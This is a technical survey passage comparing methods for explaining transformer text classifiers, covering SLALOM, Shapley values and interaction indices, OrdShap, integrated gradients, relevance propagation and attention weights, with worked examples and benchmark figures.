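$$F(t)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,v(t_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp(s(t_i))}{\sum_j \exp(s(t_j))}$$

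Suppose a text has two words, with values 2 and 0.5 and importances 1 and −1. These importances give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the log odds are 0.88 × 2 + 0.12 × 0.5 = 1.82, whereas adding the values would give 2.5. Removing the weaker word raises the log odds from 1.82 to 2, even though that word has a positive value on its own. A single score would have to be either positive or negative, so it could not show both effects. In one real film review, Leemann and colleagues found that "the" had a positive value but a very low importance, so almost any other word could outweigh it.

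SLALOM needs no access to the model's internals. If a classifier follows the formula exactly, single-token queries give the values and two-token queries give the importances. In the example, the outputs of 2 and 0.5 for the single words and 1.82 for the pair give the stronger word a weight of (1.82 − 0.5)/(2 − 0.5) = 0.88. The log of 0.88/0.12 is 2, which is the difference between the two importances. Only differences in importance matter, because adding the same number to every importance leaves the weights unchanged. A vocabulary of $m$ tokens takes $2m-1$ queries.

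Real classifiers follow the formula only roughly, and the minimal set of queries is numerically unstable, so the software fits each token's value and importance to many more outputs. A fast version queries the model with random pairs of tokens from the text, using 5,000 pairs in the main experiments. A slower version, designed for higher fidelity, deletes up to five random tokens from the full text and fits the values and importances in turn. Leemann and colleagues also ran the fast version on two GPT-4 models through OpenAI's paid interface, which returns token probabilities but no information about the network.

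Two numbers per word still cannot describe "not bad". To match the single-word outputs, "not" must have a value of −1 and "bad" a value of −2. Every weighted average of those values is negative, but the classifier returns +1 for the phrase. In SLALOM, one word can reduce another's weight but cannot reverse the sign of its value. SLALOM also ignores word order, since a weighted average does not depend on the order of its terms. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover the meaning of phrases and clauses, and they recommend it only for models known to have attention-like behaviour.

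### Results on film and restaurant reviews

Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from each real review and used each explanation to predict the change in output. The slower version of SLALOM had up to 70% less squared error than the next best method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP is a white-box attribution that passes shares of the output back through the network, and its error was close to those of LIME and Kernel SHAP.

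This is the best evidence that the format limits fidelity more than access does. A method with full access but one score per word did about as well as methods with no access, and a method with no access but two scores per word did better than all of them. But the slower version of SLALOM is fitted to texts with up to five tokens removed, which closely resembles the test, while LIME and Kernel SHAP are also fitted to texts with far more words removed. Part of the 70% may therefore come from the choice of training texts. Fitting an ordinary additive model to the same small deletions would separate this effect from that of the second score. The classifiers were also small, with two layers for film reviews and six for restaurant reviews.

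The extra number brings much less when only the ranking of words counts. In an insertion test, the researcher starts with an empty text and adds the highest-scored tokens first. A good ranking restores the prediction quickly, and the resulting area score is low. A deletion test removes the highest-scored tokens first, and a good ranking gives a high score. The results for BERT on film reviews were:

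| Method | Uses internals | Insertion (lower is better) | Deletion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLALOM, slower version | no | 0.023 | 0.901 |
| LIME | no | 0.024 | 0.875 |
| Kernel SHAP | no | 0.026 | 0.881 |
| LRP | yes | 0.030 | 0.852 |
| Integrated gradients | yes | 0.557 | 0.084 |

A caption in the paper mislabels the insertion scores as deletion scores. The text describes them correctly, and an appendix lists the deletion scores separately. Anyone who took 0.024 for a deletion score would conclude that LIME did far worse than integrated gradients, when it did far better.

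To rank words, SLALOM has to merge its two numbers into one. Leemann and colleagues use $v\,e^{s}$, which they derive from the rate at which the output changes as a word is gradually removed from the text. That rate is proportional to $e^{s}(v-F)$, where $F$ is the output for the whole text, but they drop $F$ in the last step. For the weaker word in the example, $v\,e^{s}$ is +0.18 even though removing the word raises the output, so the merged score loses the distinction that the second number was meant to add.

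### Scores as averages

The Shapley formula does not assume that the model computes a sum, so a defender of Shapley values can accept that transformers are not additive. The score of 1 for "not" is correct as an average of the word's effects with and without "bad". The false prediction about removing "not" comes from treating that average as the word's effect in one particular context.

The same reply applies to one of Leemann and colleagues' own tests. They computed Shapley values for repeated "perfect" and objected that the scores were above 1.5 in short texts and below it in long ones. But their BERT's output stays at the same level $c$ for any number of copies, so each of $k$ identical copies gets an equal share, about $c/k$. These scores describe the model accurately. A constant score of 1.5 would have described the rule in the data, which this BERT did not learn.

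The defence works for readers who want an average, but less well for those who want to know what happened in one sentence, which is the usual reason for explaining a single prediction. "Not" never changes the log odds by 1, and "bad" never leaves them unchanged. Readers can't tell from coloured highlights that the numbers behind them are averages of effects with opposite signs.

### When words need each other or repeat each other

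Averages can also be identical for classifiers that work differently. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "brilliant", and three classifiers all give it log odds of +3, starting from 0 for the empty text. The first adds 3 for either word alone and nothing more for the other. The second adds 3 only when both words are present. The third adds 1.5 for each word. In all three, each word's average contribution is 1.5.

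| Classifier | "superb" alone | "brilliant" alone | Both | Occlusion scores | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 | −3 |
| Both words are necessary | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 | +3 |
| Each word adds its share | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0 |

Shapley values are the same in all three cases, but the interaction is negative when words duplicate each other, positive when each word requires the other to have its effect, and zero when they act separately. The repeated "perfect" in the four-layer BERT is an example of the redundancy in the top row. Such redundancy is probably common in transformers because attention averages its inputs.

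In a longer text, the interaction between two words can depend on the rest. The Shapley interaction index averages it over the other words that might be present:

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\big[F(S\cup\{i,j\})-F(S\cup\{i\})-F(S\cup\{j\})+F(S)\big]$$

For "not bad" there are no other words, and the index is 4. Adding it to the Shapley values of 1 and 0 would give 5 instead of the correct 1, because each Shapley value already includes half of the interaction. Subtracting that half, 2, from each value leaves −1 for "not" and −2 for "bad", with +4 for the pair. These three numbers reproduce all four outputs exactly. They also make sense, because each word is negative on its own but the two together are positive.

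The drawback of scoring groups of words is the number of scores. A sentence of 20 words has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and a review of 200 words has 19,900 pairs and over 1.3 million triples. Calculating the index exactly requires the model's output for every subset of words, as exact Shapley values do. A pair's score is also still an average, so if "hardly" elsewhere in the sentence changes how "not" affects "bad", the pair's score doesn't show it, just as the score for "bad" didn't show the effect of "not". A complete account of $n$ words can need as many as $2^n-1$ terms, which is no simpler than a list of the model's outputs.

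Some methods for finding interactions need access to the model's internals, while others only query it. Integrated Hessians, by Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, applies integrated gradients to the scores that integrated gradients produces, to measure how one word's input affects another word's score. This requires second derivatives of the network. Archipelago, a method from 2020, uses only queries, as KernelSHAP-IQ does. It saves computation by measuring each pair of words in just two settings, with all the other words present and with all of them masked, and then merges interacting words into groups.

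Another way to keep the output readable is to score phrases. Chen, Zheng and Ji proposed a method in 2020 that builds a tree by starting with the whole text and repeatedly splitting it where the interaction between the two parts is weakest. In "The plot is dull but the acting is not bad", the method would ideally split the text at "but" early on and keep "not bad" together until near the end, giving the phrase a positive score and its individual words negative scores. Because the tree groups neighbouring words, it suits negation better than links between the start and end of a long review.

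SPEX, a 2025 method for long inputs, assumes that only a few of the possible interactions matter. If so, a limited number of well-chosen masked texts is enough to identify them, much as a few measurements can identify a signal made of a few frequencies. A model whose output depends on many weak interactions would violate this assumption.

### Redundant passages in prompts

Redundancy has drawn separate attention in work on autoregressive models, which generate text one token at a time and often receive prompts that repeat the same facts. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a method called RISE that scores blocks of a prompt, such as instructions or retrieved passages. The score of a block $C_i$ is based on conditional mutual information,

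$$I(C_i;\hat T\mid C_{\setminus i})$$

which is the information that the block carries about the model's next token $\hat T$ beyond what the other blocks $C_{\setminus i}$ already carry. Dividing by the total over all blocks turns it into a share.

They motivate this with someone who asks the way to a café. One person says to turn left and another repeats the advice. They argue that a good explanation of the left turn should credit mainly the person who spoke first and give the repetition almost nothing. But they also prove that exact duplicates both get a score of zero, since each is fully recoverable from the other, so RISE would credit neither person. Occlusion has the same fault with "superb" and "brilliant". The zero scores also contradict another of their results, that adding a redundant block leaves the scores of the existing blocks unchanged, because adding a copy of a useful block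 reduces the original's score to zero.

The experiments do not show that RISE has an advantage over occlusion either. In a test with GPT-2 on question answering, RISE and leaving out one block at a time had the same averages on both measures. In another test, with duplicated and paraphrased prompts, Sengupta and colleagues measured how much credit each method split across duplicates, where lower is better. Attention weights scored 0.29, RISE 0.50 and perturbation 0.73. Sengupta and colleagues still say RISE suppresses redundancy more strongly. Their examples make a good case that repetition distorts explanations, but a pair score of −3 for "superb" and "brilliant" handles repetition more directly than a score of zero for each word.

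### Separating a word from its position

Pair scores do not show whether a classifier depends on word order. One classifier might return +1 for "A B", −1 for "B A" and 0 for anything else, while another returns +1 whenever both words are present, in any order, and 0 otherwise. For the text "A B", masking produces the same four outputs from both: 0, 0, 0 and 1. Each word therefore has a Shapley value of one half, and the interaction is 1, for both classifiers. Any explanation based only on masking this text must be the same for the two classifiers, however many scores it reports. Distinguishing them requires querying them with the words in a different order.

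Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *OrdShap*, do this. Their method is model-agnostic. It rearranges the text according to an ordering $\sigma$, masks the words outside a set $S$, and records the output $\tilde\omega(S,\sigma)$. The score of word $i$ at position $\ell$ is

$$\gamma_{i,\ell}=\sum_{S\ni i}\ \sum_{\sigma:\,i\text{ at }\ell}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{(n-1)!\,n!}\,\big[\tilde\omega(S,\sigma)-\tilde\omega(S\setminus\{i\},\sigma)\big]$$

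This is a Shapley value for the word when it stands at position $\ell$, averaged over all arrangements of the other words. For a text of $n$ words, it gives an $n\times n$ table of scores. Two numbers summarize each word's scores. Its value importance is its average score over all positions. Its position importance is the slope of a straight line fitted to its scores against position, which is positive if the word raises the output more when it comes later.

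For the classifier that depends on order, "A" scores one half in the first position and minus one half in the second. Its value importance is 0 and its slope is −1. "B" has the opposite scores and a slope of +1. For the classifier that ignores order, both words score one half in both positions.

| For the text "A B" | Order matters | Order does not matter |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of "A" and "B" | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
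| Interaction | 1 | 1 |
| OrdShap value importance | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| OrdShap position slope | −1, +1 | 0, 0 |

The value importances are 0 even though the text gets +1. They sum to the average output over all word orders, here the average of +1 and −1, not to the output for the actual text. OrdShap's value importance therefore measures the words' average effect across shuffled versions of the sentence. For real language, most of those versions are out-of-distribution inputs.

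Hill and colleagues illustrate the method with a game in which a player draws six items: three hats, a bag and two right-hand gloves, in that order. A hat is worth 3 if it comes after the bag and nothing otherwise, and a pair of gloves is worth 2 after the bag. This sequence is worth nothing, because the hats come too early and two right-hand gloves are not a pair. Ordinary Shapley values are all zero. Under OrdShap, each hat scores 0 in first place and gains 0.3 with every later place, up to 1.5, while the bag falls from 4.5 in first place to 0 in last. The hats and the bag matter, then, but they are in the wrong places. (The discussion in the paper at one point gives the hats a negative slope, which contradicts both the payoffs and its own earlier description.)

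A straight line over positions suits this game better than it suits grammar. Suppose a classifier reacts only when "not" stands directly before "good" in a ten-word sentence. If "not" is in any of the first nine places, a random arrangement of the other words puts "good" right after it one time in nine. The scores for "not" are therefore equal at those nine places and zero at the tenth. The table shows almost no dependence on position, although the classifier depends entirely on the order of two words, because OrdShap averages over their positions relative to each other.

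Computing the scores exactly requires going through every subset in every order, about 3.7 billion combinations for ten words, so Hill and colleagues sample them instead. A regression version estimates the two summaries for all words at once from the same set of queries, so it doesn't need a separate set for each word.

Their test on text used DistilBERT and film reviews, and moved whole sentences rather than words. They shifted sentences towards the beginning or end of 200 reviews as the slopes suggested, and the classifier's output hardly changed. They then checked the value importances by keeping only the highest-scored sentences, shuffling them, and counting how often the label stayed the same. OrdShap scored 0.866, Kernel SHAP 0.863 and a random ranking 0.797. They also tried masking the highest-scored sentences, where a lower score is better, and Kernel SHAP did slightly better at 0.766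 than OrdShap at 0.779.

The differences were larger for a BERT classifier trained on hospital records, where the tokens stand for tests and drugs in the order patients received them. When the classifier predicted whether patients would stay three days or more, OrdShap scored 0.573 on the masking test in one set of records, and the best competing method scored 0.614. For film reviews, separating value from position improved the results very little, probably because the review classifier hardly used the order of sentences. The experiment provides little evidence about the order of words within a sentence, such as "not" and "bad" in "not bad".

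## Scoring words with gradients and relevance propagation

Methods that mask or shuffle words explain BERT's output for a review by running the model on altered copies of it. A classifier trained on whole sentences may behave oddly on these copies, and the scores then partly reflect that odd behaviour. Someone with access to the model's internals can avoid this by computing derivatives, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the original review.

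Derivatives also take little computation. After one forward pass of the text through the network, a single backward pass gives the derivatives for all the words. Relevance propagation takes about as much computation. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) reports that it needs two forward passes and one backward pass when memory is short, however long the text is.

### Gradients at the text as written

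A derivative measures the effect of a small change, but words are discrete and cannot change slightly. Gradient methods therefore differentiate with respect to the word's vector, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding*. Let $x_i$ be the input vector of token $i$ and $\nabla_iF$ the gradient of the log odds with respect to it. In the smaller BERT this gradient has 768 entries, which a feature attribution has to reduce to one score for the token.

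One way is to take the size of the gradient, either as the sum of its absolute entries or as the sum of their squares:

$$\lVert\nabla_iF\rVert_1=\sum_j\left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|\qquad\text{or}\qquad \lVert\nabla_iF\rVert_2^2=\sum_j\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{ij}}\right)^2$$

The sum of the absolute values of a word's gradient components and the sum of their squares both measure how sensitive the output is to the word's vector. Neither sum can be negative, so they do not show whether a word supports the label or counts against it. They can also rank words differently. If one word has the gradient (3, 0) and another has (2, 2), the absolute sums are 3 and 4, but the squared sums are 9 and 8.

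Gradient times input keeps the sign by multiplying each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the vector and adding up the products:

$$\phi_i=x_i\cdot\nabla_iF$$

Gradient times input extends the local slope in a straight line to estimate how far the output would fall if a word's vector shrank to zero. The estimate is exact for a linear model, but when a model multiplies its inputs, the scores can sum to more than the output. For $f(x,y)=xy$ at (1, 1), both derivatives are 1, so both inputs score 1 and the scores sum to 2, although the output is only 1. Both scores include the joint effect, as they did when occlusion scored "not bad". Products occur throughout BERT because attention multiplies weights by value vectors.

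A slope can also be zero even when the input matters. The function $\min(x,1)$ returns 1 at $x=2$, but a small change in $x$ has no effect there, so both gradient scores are 0. The same could happen to words of praise in a review that has more praise than the classifier needs.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, deals with both problems by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input:

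$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\cdot\int_0^1\nabla_iF\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

For $f(x,y)=xy$ at $(1,1)$ with a baseline of 0, the path runs through the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$, where both derivatives equal $\alpha$. Each derivative averages ½ along the path, so each input scores ½. For $\min(x,1)$ at $x=2$, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1. In both cases the scores sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

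Completeness holds only if a word's score is the plain sum of its 768 entries. Zhang and colleagues square the entries before adding them, which breaks completeness and removes the sign. For example, entries of +3 and −3 contribute 0 to a plain sum but 18 to a sum of squares.

Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path, which brings back the artificial inputs that gradients were supposed to avoid. Its scores therefore depend on the network's behaviour at points that no text can produce. For example, suppose $x$ and $y$ each equal 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is missing. The functions $xy$ and $xy^3$ then give the same output for all four possible texts. When both words are present, integrated gradients gives each word one half for $xy$, but for $xy^3$ it gives one quarter to the first and three quarters to the second. The method satisfies implementation invariance only for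 networks that agree on every possible vector, so two classifiers that agree on every text can still get different scores.

The result also depends on the output that the method explains. Probabilities and log odds are related by

$$\nabla_i\,p=p(1-p)\,\nabla_iF$$

At log odds of 1, the factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.20, and at log odds of 5 it is below 0.007. With two labels, gradient times input ranks the words of a text the same way for the probability and the log odds, because every word has the same factor, but the factor makes probability scores much smaller for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. With integrated gradients, the factor changes along the path, so the ranking within a text can also differ between the two outputs. Explaining only the logit for "positive" gives a score of 2 to a word that raises both logits by 2, even though the word doesn't change the probabilities.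 Achtibat and colleagues left out the final softmax for nearly all the methods they compared.

### Paths between words

A black picture is a natural baseline for images, but text has no obvious equivalent. Many implementations use the vector of the padding token, which fills short texts up to a fixed length. The straight path from "good" to that vector passes through points that match no word's vector. BERT never received such vectors in training, so Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, doubt that the gradients there are faithful.

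Their method bends the path so that it passes close to real words, while still satisfying completeness. At each step, it chooses an anchor word from the current word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. It adjusts any of the anchor's entries that don't lie between the input and the baseline, takes a gradient at the adjusted point, and continues from the anchor. A "greedy" version picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment.

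Sanyal and Ren tested BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, on three sets of film reviews. The bent-path version of integrated gradients did better than the ordinary version and other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. One of their measures was comprehensiveness, the average drop in the predicted label's probability after removing the 20% of words with the highest scores.

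Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that the usual path moves all the words at once, so halfway along it every word is a blend of the original word and the baseline, and the sentence may mean something different. Sequential integrated gradients moves one word at a time and leaves the others unchanged. Enguehard also replaced the padding baseline with [MASK], arguing that pre-training teaches BERT to treat [MASK] as a stand-in for any word, while the padding vector is untrained and might happen to lie near a particular word.

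The results for DistilBERT on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, can be compared across the two papers, since gradient times input, which uses no baseline, scores 0.112 in both:

| Method | Baseline | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | padding | 0.248 |
| Discretized, greedy version | padding | 0.310 |
| Integrated gradients | [MASK] | 0.445 |
| Discretized, greedy version | [MASK] | 0.384 |
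| Sequential | [MASK] | 0.473 |

Changing the baseline improved integrated gradients about three times as much as bending the path did, and with [MASK] as the baseline, the straight path did better than the bent one. Enguehard concludes that the gaps between words matter less than Sanyal and Ren supposed. Poor results for integrated gradients, such as those in Leemann and colleagues' test on film reviews, may therefore depend partly on the baseline. Researchers have continued to look for better paths. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) propose another non-linear path close to real words and report that it beats existing methods on almost all measures for sentiment and question answering.

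Enguehard's own completeness result puts the success of the sequential method in a different light. If $\bar x^{\,i}$ is the text with word $i$ replaced by [MASK], the word's entries sum to

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}=F(x)-F(\bar x^{\,i})$$

before normalisation. This is the occlusion score of the word, with [MASK] as the replacement. Normalisation divides all the scores in a text by the same number, so sequential integrated gradients ranks words exactly as occlusion does, apart from numerical error in the integral. Instead of occlusion's one forward pass per word, the sequential method needs 50 forward and backward passes per word with Enguehard's settings, and took about five days to explain BERT's output on 2,000 long reviews. The best result in the table thus belongs to a score that anyone can compute without access to the network.

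### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced for image networks in 2015, starts with the output as the total relevance and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time. Its central principle is conservation: each layer's relevance should sum to the same total,

$$\sum_i R_i^{(0)}=\dots=\sum_i R_i^{(L)}=F(x)$$

In a linear layer, input $i$ contributes $z_{ij}=x_iw_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, and gets back relevance in proportion to that contribution:

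$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\sum_k z_{kj}\big)}\,R_j$$

If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron with relevance 2, they receive relevance scores of 3 and −1. If they contribute 3 and −2.99, the contributions sum to only 0.01, and without the small constant $\varepsilon$ the scores would be 600 and −598. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), which uses relevance scores in multimodal language models, still warns of this instability.

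Transformers contain two operations that this rule does not cover. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) studied them by rewriting gradient times input as a rule for passing relevance backwards, then checking which parts of the network conserved total relevance.

Layer normalisation fails the check almost completely. BERT uses it after each attention and feed-forward step to centre a vector and rescale it to a standard size. Making the centred vector 1% longer therefore leaves the result unchanged. Gradient times input, summed over the vector, measures exactly this response to a change in length, so it comes out close to zero even if the vector is essential to the prediction. Ali and colleagues showed that the fraction of relevance that survives is

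$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the small constant that prevents division by zero in the normalisation. With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, about one millionth gets through.

Attention breaks conservation because a word affects a head's output both through its value vector and through the attention weights. Ali and colleagues found that, for centred inputs, the relevance at a head's input and output differs by a term that depends on the covariance between the comparison scores and the token vectors. The covariance is rarely zero, since the scores are computed from the same vectors.

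They solve this by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation in layer normalisation as constants during the backward pass. Both operations then become linear, and the method only requires running gradient times input on the modified network. Later papers call the method CP-LRP, for "conservative propagation".

Ali and colleagues ran an insertion test that started from a sentence of [UNK] tokens and measured the area under the curve of the correct label's probability, so higher scores are better. Nearly all the improvement over gradient times input came from fixing layer normalisation. On SST-2, gradient times input scored 0.847. Fixing attention alone gave 0.855, fixing layer normalisation alone gave 0.907, and fixing both gave 0.908. On long film reviews, fixing attention alone lowered the score from 0.920 to 0.911, while fixing both raised it to 0.939.

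Holding the attention weights constant hides some of the effects of context. If "not" changes how much [CLS] attends to "bad", the attribution score for "not" omits that change. The score can include only what "not" passes on through its own value vector.

AttnLRP sends relevance through the attention weights as well. When two numbers are multiplied, each gets half the relevance, which is also their Shapley value with a baseline of zero. For the product of attention weights $A$ and values $V$ with output $O$, the share of one weight is

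$$R_{A_{ji}}=\sum_p\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}+\varepsilon}\,R_{jp}$$

and the values get the other half by the same formula, summed over $j$. The weights' half then has to pass through the softmax to the comparison scores $Z$:

$$R_{Z_{ji}}=Z_{ji}\Big(R_{A_{ji}}-A_{ji}\sum_k R_{A_{jk}}\Big)$$

This step does not conserve relevance among the scores. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by arguing that part of a softmax's output does not come from its inputs, since a softmax over three zeros still returns one third for each. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) had spread this leftover part equally over the inputs. Achtibat and colleagues found that most variants that enforce strict conservation at the softmax can become numerically unstable. They kept Ali and colleagues' solution for layer normalisation.

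Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters by removing tokens in order of their scores, once from lowest to highest and once from highest to lowest, and measuring the area between the two curves. On film reviews, AttnLRP scored 2.50, CP-LRP 1.72, integrated gradients 1.23 and gradient times input 0.12. On predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, AttnLRP scored 10.93 and CP-LRP 7.85. They also claim a large advantage over perturbation methods, but the only one they ran on language models was AtMan, which suppresses tokens inside the attention layers. They tested Kernel SHAP only on images because they considered that it needed too much computation for the larger models.

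### Two comparisons on BERT

The AttnLRP paper's main tests did not include BERT. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, compared the methods on BERT and other models with a task from grammar. A model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and the explanation should point to the verb's subject. They used about 29,000 natural examples, explained the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, and kept only correct predictions. The table gives the share of cases in which the subject was among the two highest-scored tokens:

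| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

On BERT-base, the plain gradient norm did as well as AttnLRP, but on Llama it was hardly better than chance. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results differ so much between model families. They also computed both norms and reported only the better one, which can't be identified without knowing the right answer. The subject is the right answer only if the model relied on it, and in "These dogs bark", BERT could take the plural from "these" instead.

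In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead measured how closely the scores match occlusion scores. They fine-tuned BERT-base on film reviews and correlated each method's scores with the occlusion scores for the predicted logit. On short texts, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On long reviews, it was 0.26, 0.25 and 0.00, respectively. Treating attention weights as constants improved the match most in the middle and later layers.

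You and colleagues treat occlusion as the reference, but occlusion misses words that repeat each other, which are common in long reviews. When they removed tokens from long reviews by score, highest first or lowest first, the gap between the two orders was 6.75 for CP-LRP and 6.36 for AttnLRP, but only 3.14 for occlusion. On short texts, the gaps were nearly equal, between 0.78 and 0.83. A low correlation with occlusion is therefore weak evidence against a method on long texts.

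### What access to the internals adds

Relevance propagation can give different explanations to two classifiers that return the same log odds for every text. Anyone who thinks such classifiers may still reason differently will see this as its main advantage over masking. But the scores can also differ for causes unrelated to how the classifiers reason. You et al. give the example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, AttnLRP's equal split gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they are 12, 6 and 6.

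You et al. checked this on small image classifiers with a simplified attention that has no softmax, so the order of multiplication can be changed without changing the function. AttnLRP's scores for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79. BERT's softmax prevents the same rearrangement, so the experiment does not show how large the problem is in BERT. However, software that automates relevance propagation has to choose how to divide the computation into steps. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), for example, follows the graph of operations that the differentiation library recorded.

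The internals also make it possible to score positions separately. BERT's input vector is the sum of a word vector, a position vector and a segment vector, so gradient times input splits into three parts:

$$x_i\cdot\nabla_iF=x_i^{\text{word}}\cdot\nabla_iF+x_i^{\text{position}}\cdot\nabla_iF+x_i^{\text{segment}}\cdot\nabla_iF$$

Masking a word cannot separate the contribution of the word itself from that of its position. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls positional attribution the missing ingredient in explaining transformers. However, a position score describes how the output responds to a change in one vector, not the effect of swapping two words.

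None of this removes the limit of one score per word. Suppose the classifier computes either the product $xy$ or the average $(x+y)/2$, with both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0:

| Method | Scores for $xy$ | Scores for $(x+y)/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
| Integrated gradients | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| CP-LRP, with $x$ as the attention weight | 0, 1 | ½, ½ |
| AttnLRP | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

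Integrated gradients and AttnLRP return the same scores for the product and the sum, just as Shapley values did for words that affect the output only together and words that contribute separately. The other two methods return different scores for the two cases, but CP-LRP gives $x$ a score of 0, as if the attention weight had no effect, and a user who sees only the scores 1 and 1 cannot tell whether they came from a product or a sum. AttnLRP can trace the influence of "not" on "bad" through every layer of BERT, but at the input it adds all the relevance that reaches a word into one score.

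Relevance propagation scores every hidden neuron before that final addition. Achtibat and colleagues applied these scores to Phi-1.5, a small language model that completed a sentence about where ice bears live with "Arctic". A neuron in layer 17 stood out, and the texts that activated it most were about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store.

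## Attention weights and decomposed token vectors as explanations

Relevance propagation needs special rules for attention, but the attention weights themselves can seem to offer a simpler explanation. BERT computes them for every prediction, and $\alpha_{ij}$ measures how strongly token $i$ attends to token $j$. If "not" affects how BERT represents "bad", the weight from "bad" to "not" seems to show this directly, without masking text or computing gradients.

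*Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes tools that display attention weights as heatmaps or as lines between words. Some of these tools also let users change a weight and watch the effect. But scoring each word requires combining many weights. The smaller BERT has 144 attention heads, so a 20-token text has 57,600 weights. A common shortcut is to average, over all heads, only the weights from [CLS] to the other tokens, because the classifier uses only the [CLS] vector.

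### The dispute over attention in recurrent networks

The early experiments mostly used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and update a hidden state. These were usually bidirectional LSTMs, which read the text in both directions and produce one hidden state per word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the hidden states and passes it to the output layer. Because these models had only one set of attention weights, researchers could change them without changing the hidden states or the output layer.

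Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, different weights should produce a different prediction. They first shuffled each text's weights 100 times, keeping the hidden states fixed, and recorded the median change in the output. They then searched each text for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured how different the weights were with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights on entirely different words.

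In one negative film review that Jain and Wallace tested, the network's attention focused on "waste". They searched for very different weights that would give nearly the same output, and found a set that favoured "was" instead. The output stayed at 0.01, which is strongly negative. Shuffling the attention weights changed it by a median of only 0.006. They found such alternative weights for many texts in all their datasets. The clearest exception was hospital records of patients whom the network classified as diabetic, probably because a few words decide those cases. Attention also agreed only weakly with gradient and leave-one-out scores.

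These results are less strange given that the LSTM mixes information between words before the attention layer. If it has carried the effect of "waste" into the hidden states of neighbouring words, each of those states may produce the same negative output by itself, in which case any weighted average of them will too. The heatmap labels each hidden state with the word at its position, although the state also contains information from other words. BERT has the same problem from its second layer on.

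Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding about correlations but objected to how Jain and Wallace searched for alternative attention weights. A trained network uses the same parameters to compute the attention weights for every text, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text. Film reviews in one dataset averaged 179 words, so for a typical review they could adjust about 179 weights and had to preserve only one output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could be an explanation without being the only one.

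"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests. One replaced the learned weights with equal weights. On news articles, this lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the network hardly needed attention there and its weights could not explain much. On diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test trained the same network from eight random starting points to measure how much the weights vary with the starting point alone. They were fairly stable for short film-review sentences but varied widely for records without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for those records less surprising.

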